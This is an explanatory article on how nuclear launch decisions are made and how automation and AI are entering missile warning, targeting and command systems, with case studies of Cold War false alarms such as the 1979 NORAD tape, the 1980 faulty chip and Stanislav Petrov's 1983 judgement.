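# How automation could change the roles of people and machines in nuclear deterrence and decision-making

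## How is a decision to use nuclear weapons made?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect nuclear retaliation that outweighs any gain. Nine states own nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each needs a way to detect an attack, inform whoever may order a response, and send that order to the crews who hold the weapons. The people, procedures and equipment that do this are usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Machines have done part of this work since the 1950s, and some of these states are now adding artificial intelligence. How much that matters depends on which step a machine performs and how much time the people working with it have.

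### Deterrence and second strike

A threat to retaliate deters only if its target thinks the defender will probably carry it out. The threat's credibility is how likely the target thinks retaliation is. The target may doubt that the defender would want to retaliate, since firing back would not undo the damage and could bring more. It may also hope that a large enough surprise attack would leave the defender with no weapons to fire.

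A state can deter a first strike by having second-strike capability, which means that enough of its weapons and command system would survive a nuclear attack for it to hit back. Winnefeld (2019), a retired US admiral, argues that stable deterrence depends on no state being able to carry out a successful first strike on another. The United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers partly for this reason. An attacker can aim at missile silos because they do not move, but a submarine at sea is very hard to find, and bombers can leave their bases once a crisis begins.

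Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Many officials therefore call NC3 the "fourth leg" of the US force, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) report in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. An attacker who could kill the president or cut the links to the crews might escape retaliation without having to find any submarines. The command posts therefore have airborne back-ups. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes a command aircraft ready to take off within minutes from randomly chosen bases, and a second type that can launch land-based missiles if the control centres on the ground cannot.

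### From warning to launch

The US procedure is the best documented. Only the president may order nuclear use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of the system, nonetheless considers this a strength in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, because it takes the decision away from the military.

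Much of the decision is made years in advance. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how each US president issues new written guidance or keeps the existing guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn this into more detailed instructions. Military planners then pick targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The president gets a short menu of strike options in a "black book", which an aide carries in a briefcase wherever the president goes. The book used to be thicker, and Jimmy Carter complained that he could not use it quickly. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in Omaha that runs the nuclear forces, can put together a small new option during a crisis, but a new plan for hundreds of weapons would take too long.

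Suppose Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost immediately. Ground stations process the data and send them to STRATCOM, the Pentagon's command centre, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that watches for air and missile attacks. NORAD analysts compare the detection with other sensor data and intelligence, and call the sensor sites to check what their displays show. NORAD's commander then judges whether North America is under attack.

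To confirm a missile attack, the Department of Defense looks for two independent sources based on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and radar. A fault that affects one kind of sensor is less likely to affect the other. But the radars detect missiles only about ten minutes into flight, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radar data arrive.

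If the warning teams are confident enough, officers bring the president into an emergency conference with whichever advisers they can reach. The commander of STRATCOM explains the threat and the options. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the call becomes a formal decision conference, which the Pentagon's command centre runs. The president can pick an option from the black book, ask for a different one, or wait.

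To give an order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code proves that the speaker is the president, but it does not launch weapons. The command centre then sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, and codes to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. The crews compare the authentication codes with those in their own safes. A submarine launch takes four people. On land, five crews of two officers share a squadron of 50 missiles. Only two crews need to turn their keys to launch, so the launch would go ahead even if the other three refused. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

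### How long it takes

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates how many minutes each step of a U.S. response to a Russian attack would take. These estimates are one expert's reconstruction, and they assume that the missiles would take about half an hour to arrive.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are |
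| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The commander of STRATCOM briefs the president |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates, while radars begin to track the missiles |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives the order and proves their identity |
| 18 to 20 | The command centre transmits the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
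| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35 to 40 | US submarines begin to fire |

That gives the president one minute of briefing and seven minutes to think. The Congressional Research Service also cites estimates of less than ten minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, gives a figure of 18 to 28 minutes, but he subtracts only the time needed to launch (two minutes for land-based missiles, twelve for submarine missiles) from a half-hour flight. Detection, assessment and the calls to the president still have to fit into that time.

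A missile from a submarine near the US coast might arrive in about 15 minutes. If every step took as long as Blair estimates, the president would have no time to deliberate. The briefing would end at minute 10, and giving the order, transmitting it and carrying it out would take the other five minutes. Officers would presumably work faster in such a case. Knight-Boyle expects that in a massive surprise attack the duty commanders would call the president immediately, instead of going through increasingly senior officials first as usual. That might save a few minutes.

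These deadlines exist because the United States keeps the option of launch under attack, which means firing after warning of incoming missiles and before they land. Many writers use "launch on warning" to mean much the same thing. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, Blair traces the procedure to the early 1960s, when ballistic missiles first threatened to destroy the command system within half an hour. The National Security Archive (2019) records that US land-based missiles stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended. The time pressure comes from the threat to the silos, the command system and the president. Submarines do not need the option to save their missiles, and in Blair's timeline they start firing only after Russian warheads have landed.

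Critics want to drop the option to launch promptly, or at least to add an explicit plan for a delayed response, which Winnefeld thinks would make everyone safer. US sensors and computers produced false warnings several times during the Cold War, and a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. They also think that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The defenders are right that a president is free to wait, but it is harder to know what a president would do with seven minutes left and advisers warning that the silos are about to be destroyed. No president has had to make that choice in a real attack, so neither side can cite a case that would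 settle the disagreement.

Many nuclear decisions would allow more time than this. A war in Europe might reach the nuclear threshold over days, and the president can order first use when no missile is incoming. In either case, officers could take time to ask questions. Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that he would have wanted to know why the president was asking about nuclear weapons at all. Members of the military must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

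### Who may give the order elsewhere

Russia, like the United States, runs a large network from the Cold War under a single decision-maker, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). In France the president has the authority to use nuclear weapons. In Britain the prime minister has it, and also leaves sealed letters aboard the submarines with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. China's forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, and outsiders do not know how far he could act without its other members. India and Pakistan have more collective arrangements, each with a command authority headed by the prime minister.

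### Always and never

Whoever gives the order, nuclear weapons must always work when it comes, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without authorization. Measures that make the weapons more certain to work when ordered tend to make accidental or unauthorized use more likely. Feaver and Geers call this the always-never dilemma in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, and add that the weapons also require unusually strict civilian control.

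Under pre-delegation, a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions, such as a sudden attack that cuts off contact with Washington. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior US commanders held such authority. This made retaliation more certain if the president died. But a commander with this authority must have everything he needs to issue a valid order, so no lock or code could stop him from issuing an unauthorised one. Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they delegate this power early in a crisis. Locks and two-person rules carry the opposite risk, because a failure in either could block a genuine order.

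Warning systems can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to warn of a real attack, and a false positive is a warning when there is no attack. A false negative threatens "always", since the attack might destroy the forces or kill the president before anyone reacts.

Cortino and Murphy define the "never" requirement as no launch without the president's authority and none by accident. False alarms are less directly linked to this requirement than they seem, because a president who believes a false alarm and orders a launch has given a valid order. The codes would match and the crews would have every reason to obey. All the safeguards against unauthorised use could work and the country would still have started a nuclear war by mistake. Preventing this depends on the quality of the warning and the judgement of the people who read it.

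With a given set of sensors, operators who set the system to react to weaker signals will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Better information, for example from a second kind of sensor, can reduce both errors. A government's response to a doubtful warning also depends on its forces. It can wait if it trusts its submarines to survive a first strike, but not if it fears losing everything. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, worry that AI could deepen such fears and push some states towards launch under attack. They add that relying more on AI may increase the risks from both missed attacks and false alarms.

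### One warning, handled in different ways

An imaginary warning illustrates the terms people use for machines in this chain. Suppose a satellite records a bright source of heat in northern Russia.

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did or could do. Some automation follows a fixed rule, such as software that raises an alert whenever a heat source stays above a set brightness for a set time. An engineer can explain the alert by looking up the rule. In this field, artificial intelligence mostly means systems that learn their behaviour from data. A model trained on recordings of test launches, forest fires and reflected sunlight might estimate an 80 per cent chance that a heat source is a missile, and its builders might struggle to explain the number. Its training data would also include no nuclear attacks. Su and colleagues report wide concern about how few nuclear crises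 there are to train on.

A decision-support system analyses information or proposes options, and a person makes the choice. In the example, it might predict where the missile will land, or list possible responses with estimated casualties for each. It can use fixed rules or a learned model.

The phrases about a "loop" describe what a person can do at a given step. Take the step at which the alert leaves the warning centre for the president's conference:

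- With a human in the loop, the alert goes nowhere until an officer approves it.
- With a human on the loop, the software sends the alert by itself, but an officer is watching and can stop it.
- With the human out of the loop, the alert goes through once someone has switched the system on, and nobody has a part in it after that.

Each label applies to a single task, and a decision to use nuclear weapons involves many. Software could detect a missile launch without human involvement, an officer could supervise while it combines the satellite and radar data, and the president could still have to approve any strike. A government's promise to keep a human in the loop for the launch decision therefore doesn't cover how the warning is produced. Su and colleagues found that each country has its own understanding of "human control", which may mean a human in the loop, a human on the loop or some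 other arrangement.

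## Which of these tasks do machines already do, and what is being added?

In the American system, machines have long done much of the work of detecting launches and carrying orders to the crews, while people judge the warning and choose a response. Most of what US officials now want from AI concerns the steps between detecting a launch and sending orders.

The evidence about current and planned automation varies in quality. Official statements show what a government wants others to think it intends, and contract records show what it is trying to buy, which may never work or enter service. Press reports in this field often repeat companies' claims about their own products. Because governments keep the details of nuclear command secret, much of what experts write is inference.

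### The Cold War inventory

Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, traces how the US system grew, and much of the Cold War column below comes from his account.

| Task | Cold War | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radars watched for bombers and missiles, and infrared satellites joined them in 1970 | Radars and satellites detect and track possible launches semi-automatically |
| Combining data | Computers merged radar reports on bombers | Software processes the data, and analysts compare the results from different sensors |
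| Judging whether an attack is real | NORAD officers | NORAD officers |
| Proposing options | Staff wrote plans in advance | Staff write plans in advance, and STRATCOM can add a small option in a crisis |
| Targeting | From 1960, a joint Air Force and Navy staff chose targets | Military planners choose targets, and lawyers check the plans |
| Sending orders | Radio networks, satellites and airborne command posts carried orders to the crews | Encrypted messages reach the crews, who authenticate them and turn the keys |
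| Maintenance and cyber defence | Technicians looked after mostly analogue equipment | Technicians look after a mix of old and digital equipment, and AI has begun to help with cyber defence |

The computers that merged radar reports belonged to SAGE, an air defence network that the United States began in the early 1950s. The first two letters stood for "semi-automatic". The machines assembled a picture of the sky, and operators decided how to respond. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a similar division of work in today's missile warning, in which machines detect and track a possible launch and people work out what it means.

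The United States also kept warning and firing in separate organisations. NORAD assessed attacks, and Strategic Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor, would have carried out the response. Hays writes that this separation reduced the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. The Soviet Union automated more of the launch process, with a system called Perimeter for passing on launch orders after an attack on the leadership.

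### Detecting launches and combining the data

At this step, companies and officials mostly want fewer mistakes and faster processing. According to press reports that Agahi cites, in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.

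In February 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, called for bids on cheap sensors that can track missiles and tell decoys from real threats, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports. The unit hopes to demonstrate the sensors in orbit within two years.

The other call, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), closed on 24 September and is more ambitious. The unit wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, and ideally within two. The software should also predict how threats will behave and find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". The unit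 has left open how much a person would do, since alerts could go to an analyst in the loop, a person on the loop, or an automated process.

The call covers space and missile threats in general. It is reasonable to infer that nuclear warning officers would use the result, since they watch for many of the same missiles.

If they did, the software could weaken the rule that a warning needs two independent sources. If one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a fault in the program could affect both, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence. The Defense Innovation Unit asks bidders to supply confidence scores and a record of where each piece of data came from. An officer could use that record to check the satellite and radar results separately, if there were time.

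### Judging whether an attack is real

Agahi suggests two ways AI could help NORAD's officers with their judgement. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. Agahi doubts that AI could tell whether a real launch is a threat, because that depends on the political and military situation.

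Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, may bring AI closer to this judgement. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, says in a statement that missile defences, tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". In late 2025 and early 2026 it signed 20 agreements with 12 companies under its programme for interceptors in orbit.

Admiral Richard Correll, who now commands STRATCOM, told senators before his appointment that STRATCOM and US Space Command were working together on Golden Dome's critical requirements. His written answers, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, said these include "Integrated Threat Warning Attack Assessment", the military's name for detecting an attack and judging what it is. This suggests that software built for Golden Dome would also shape what nuclear warning officers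 see.

The Army wants AI to make some of the shield's firing decisions too. *How AI Is Revolutionizing Defense*, in the trade publication ExecutiveBiz, quotes Major General Frank Lozano, who expects to program trigger points at which the software must hand a decision back to a person. The shield fires interceptors, not nuclear weapons, so a mistake would do far less damage. But they would have to fire in the same few minutes in which the president was deciding whether to retaliate.

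### Proposing options and choosing targets

The clearest official statement about AI in nuclear command comes from General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor. In March 2025, he told a Senate subcommittee that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" (Cotton, 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*). In the passage, which Hays quotes, Cotton saw opportunities to move towards "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). He also promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decision.

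"Accelerate" could mean anything from sorting incoming reports to drafting strike options. Cotton gave examples in October 2024, when he suggested using AI to automate data collection and share data with allies faster, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. Correll was less specific when he took over the command and wanted to use "data advantage, for decision advantage", according to the magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025).

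Software that drafted options would change what a president could ask for in a crisis, because STRATCOM now has time to write only small new ones. US leaders have wanted more flexibility for decades. Hays notes that Jimmy Carter's Presidential Directive 59 called for more flexible targeting in 1980. Judging from how planning works now, a program that could rebuild a large plan in hours would make the president less dependent on prepared options, but it would leave lawyers and planners far less time to check the result.

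The evidence on targeting comes from conventional war. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses AI to interpret drone and satellite footage. According to the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, military leaders say Maven has greatly cut the time needed to find and strike targets, but many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Agahi reports that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Agahi cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

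Nuclear planners choose most of their targets long in advance, so they have less need for speed. Mobile missile launchers are the main exception, because they may have moved since the planners last looked.

### Orders, maintenance and cyber defence

Officials are most cautious about the launch order. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on messages from commanders and the need for human action to carry out an order. Air Force Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promises in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* that the president will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

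The equipment that carries the order is nevertheless changing. Hays writes that engineers are only now replacing many analogue parts with digital ones, which gives hackers new openings. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) by Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

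Cyber defence is one part of nuclear command where AI is already in use, and Scharre and Depp (2026) cite it as an example of continuing progress. Errors in cyber defence could affect a launch decision. For example, a program that blocks suspicious messages could block a genuine order, which would threaten the "always" half of the always-never dilemma.

There is less evidence about maintenance. An official quoted by The War Zone proposed using AI to find trends in historical data and make predictions from them. One obvious use would be forecasting when equipment will fail. Shanahan expects AI to be valuable and pose little risk in warhead design and in work on nuclear weapons safety and security.

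Shanahan also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier about adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture". Shanahan may have meant only the decision to launch, where Cotton and Gebara both promised that people would stay in charge. If he meant all of NC3, his claim was already doubtful when he wrote it.

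### Other nuclear states

Outsiders know much less about the other nuclear states. Vladimir Putin said in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system, so China is evidently adding machines at the sensing step. His statement does not show how much of the interpretation China leaves to software. Correll told senators that Russia and China are modernising their nuclear forces, but a state can buy new missiles and submarines without automating its command system.

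Britain hosts a radar in the US missile-warning network at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, so changes to American warning software could also reach British officers, though this is an inference. Britain, France and the United States promised human control over nuclear use in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, and China agreed to the principle with the United States in 2024, but neither commitment lists what machines do. One of the few public claims about India and Pakistan comes from an American company that says it watched Pakistani bases during a crisis.

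Shanahan writes that many ordinary military networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the US nuclear system, and that the line between ordinary and nuclear systems is even less clear in some other nuclear states. For those states, there may be no definite answer to whether AI is "in" nuclear command.

### How far has AI got?

In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy for integrating AI across all military functions (Machi, 2026, *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy*). Nuclear command is a low priority within that effort, according to Scharre and Depp, who wrote in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat." The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work.

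In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support around nuclear forces. It could affect how leaders detect threats, read warnings and judge an opponent's intentions. Williams thinks keeping a human in the loop is not enough if the human relies on AI's assessments.

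The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Scharre and Depp describe where the Pentagon is putting its effort, while Williams describes what might influence a nuclear decision. Both include intelligence analysis, so if Scharre and Depp are right about the Pentagon's priorities, AI is spreading fastest in the work that Williams worries about.

One weakness in Williams's case is that many of the uses she has in mind come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so it is partly an inference that the same tools influence nuclear assessments. But STRATCOM has taken the possibility seriously. In his October 2024 remarks, Cotton called for research on the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

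### Stopping a missile before launch

Some outside systems are meant to act against an opponent's missiles before launch. The Pentagon calls such operations "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a timeline that runs from left to right. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term to a 2014 memo in which the heads of the Army and Navy called for a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defence. The term now covers cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers.

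The New Republic also reports that such operations weakened North Korea's missile tests during the Obama administration. This is hard to verify because missile tests often fail for ordinary engineering reasons.

A Pentagon review of missile defence, published about five years after the memo, included attacks on missiles before launch, along with interceptors and passive protection such as hardened shelters. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the option to attack before launch amounts to a first-strike capability. Such attacks appeal to a defender because a missile destroyed on the ground needs no interceptor. But an opponent who sees the preparations cannot easily tell whether they are meant to stop one missile or disarm its whole force.

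Left-of-launch operations need early and accurate predictions, which AI could help provide. The New Republic cites Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions and has tracked North Korean launches for an unnamed government client. The New Republic infers from this that the software could support left-of-launch operations. That is plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone has used the software that way.

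The New Republic reports that one of the company's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were correct. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were about. A program can score well by correctly predicting on most days that nothing will happen, and still be wrong on the rare day when something does. A commander considering a pre-emptive strike would need to know how often the program had predicted a launch that did not happen.

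Rhombus also says it helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear escalation it resembled. If the company's account is accurate, the same kind of monitoring that could prompt a strike can also show that there is no reason for one.

### How a nuclear decision can change while nuclear command stays the same

Nuclear decisions normally draw on outside information. US doctrine lists five functions of nuclear command, and Shanahan notes that one of them, situation monitoring, includes gathering information on possible targets and world events. Much of this information comes from intelligence systems that also serve conventional forces.

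Suppose an AI program that studies satellite photographs reports that Russia is moving its mobile missiles out of their garrisons. An analyst includes this in a summary, and a second analyst uses the summary to write that Russia may be preparing to attack. The next day a satellite detects heat from an unidentified source. NORAD's sensors, procedures and software have not changed, but its officers now have a reason to expect an attack.

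A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the heat signal is 20 times as likely to appear if an attack is under way as if there is none. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after the signal equal the odds before it multiplied by 20:

- If the officers previously put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, the signal should raise it to about 2 per cent.
- If the intelligence report had already persuaded them that the chance was 1 in 10, the same signal should raise it to about 69 per cent.

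These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. When sensor evidence is ambiguous, people's conclusions depend largely on what they already believe. If the program mistook a routine exercise for preparations to attack, the officers could reason correctly from its report and still reach the wrong answer. A correct report that the movements were routine would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack and make a false alarm easier to dismiss.

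The rule about two independent sources gives some protection, because the estimate should fall sharply if the radars later find nothing. But a president might decide before the radar data arrive. When a president is considering first use, there may be no missile for a second sensor to confirm or rule out, so the decision would depend largely on intelligence about what the opponent is doing and intends to do.

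It may also be hard to tell, even at the time, that AI played a part. Federal agencies are already testing language models, and Shanahan warns that text from these models could enter nuclear planning unlabelled. An officer receiving the second analyst's report in the example above would see a human author's name on it. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

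AI outside nuclear command can also affect the other side's decisions. Shanahan thinks AI-assisted surveillance would be especially destabilising if it could reliably find mobile launchers or submarines at sea. A government that feared losing those weapons would have more reason to fire early in a crisis, even if neither country had changed its command system.

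## What did people do when warning systems were wrong?

Doubtful warnings were routine during the Cold War. When US sensors picked up something unexplained, duty officers at the main command posts discussed it on a conference call. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater 1980), records 147 calls about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly two a week. Four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers. None led to a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president.

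Historians return most often to five false alarms, three American and two Russian.

### The Moon, October 1960

A new American radar at Thule in Greenland, built to give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the Moon, which the system identified as a possible missile threat. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues record in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* that the system predicted no impact points, and that both NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC) treated the alarm as false. A radar tracking a real missile can estimate where it will land, so the missing impact points were a reason for doubt. The officers also knew that the radar had been operating for less than a week. Engineers later added filters to remove such echoes.

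Popular accounts of the episode are more dramatic. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), the radar signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* (Gulf News) says NORAD went to its highest alert level. Another well-known detail is that NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. Wainstein and colleagues mention none of this. Because they were writing a classified history for the Department of Defense, they are the better source on the alert level, but they give the episode only a few sentences.

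### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. The data came from a realistic simulation. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the data as showing the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the false alarm of 9 November 1979 in a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and its staff could not tell at first that the attack was unreal. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute their officers noticed contradictions. The radars were working normally but had detected no missiles, and the satellites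 had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in under six minutes; the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

Brown assured Carter in a memo that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists disagrees, and describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown had access to the military's reports, but he also wanted to reassure Congress and the allies, and the memo ends with points to make to them.

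The cause is uncertain too. Early press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulated attack was part of a software test, and nobody could explain how it had reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

The best-known story about this alarm may actually describe one from the following year. Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, wrote that William Odom, a military assistant, woke National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. These details fit the following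 year's alarm at least as well. That alarm began at 2:26 in the morning, Odom followed the conference call that night, and the cause was a fault that turned zeros into twos.

### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, whose officers saw no sign of an attack and could not see what their own equipment was sending.

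SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's screens showed submarine missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce.
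- The command posts were seeing different attacks.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference largely to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically set off other precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. They succeeded, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown later told a surprised Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests. The National Security Archive suggests that later attempts may have failed, which would reconcile the two accounts.

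After the June alarms, NORAD changed the format of the test messages and gave its officers a display of the messages they were sending. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data in most conditions before alerting the crews.

### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Relations with Washington were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

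Petrov had only a few minutes to decide. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) estimated that Soviet leaders would usually have had no more than ten minutes to respond to a confirmed attack, so any time he spent checking would have left them less. In later interviews he said he had been far from certain, but gave several reasons for reporting a false alarm. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. As an engineer, he knew that the system had gone into service with faults. Operators looking at the satellite images could not see a missile. The ground radars showed nothing either, though it was too early for them to have detected a real missile.

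Most of these details come from Petrov's own memory, and he told the story publicly only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His importance is also in dispute. He had no authority to launch anything, and Russian diplomats at the United Nations said in 2006 that no government would have fired on evidence from a single system. Even if that was the policy, his superiors would have faced a harder decision with less time to make it if Petrov had reported an attack. They later reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm.

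### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners worried about a single missile because one warhead exploding high above the country could blind the radars before a larger attack.

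Norway had notified the Russian government weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase, and he conferred with his military chiefs. After several minutes, the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Russia and the United States were not in a crisis at the time, which made a surprise attack very unlikely.

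Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Accounts differ on whether any nuclear forces went on higher alert, and sceptics suspect that he exaggerated the episode to look strong during the war in Chechnya. This alarm differs from the other four because the radar worked properly. It detected a real rocket, but people were mistaken about what the rocket might be.

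### VRYAN and the war scare

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, relied on a computer model for a slower kind of warning. The model, called VRYAN after a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", compared Soviet and American strength. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews US intelligence, it was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that attacking first might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped* quotes the board's finding that the model used more than 40,000 weighted elements.

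The people who chose what went into the model were looking for an attack. In a secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB chief Yuri Andropov told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. Headquarters gave its officers in the United States long lists of evidence to look for. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who defected to Britain, later said his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe the signs themselves.

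Suppose officers report every light left on late in a defence ministry, but not the evenings when the building is dark. A model that adds up such signs will show a growing danger whenever officers search harder, even if nothing has changed in the ministry. Leaders who then order more searching will get more confirmation. We can only infer how far this distorted VRYAN's results, but the officers' instructions make some distortion likely.

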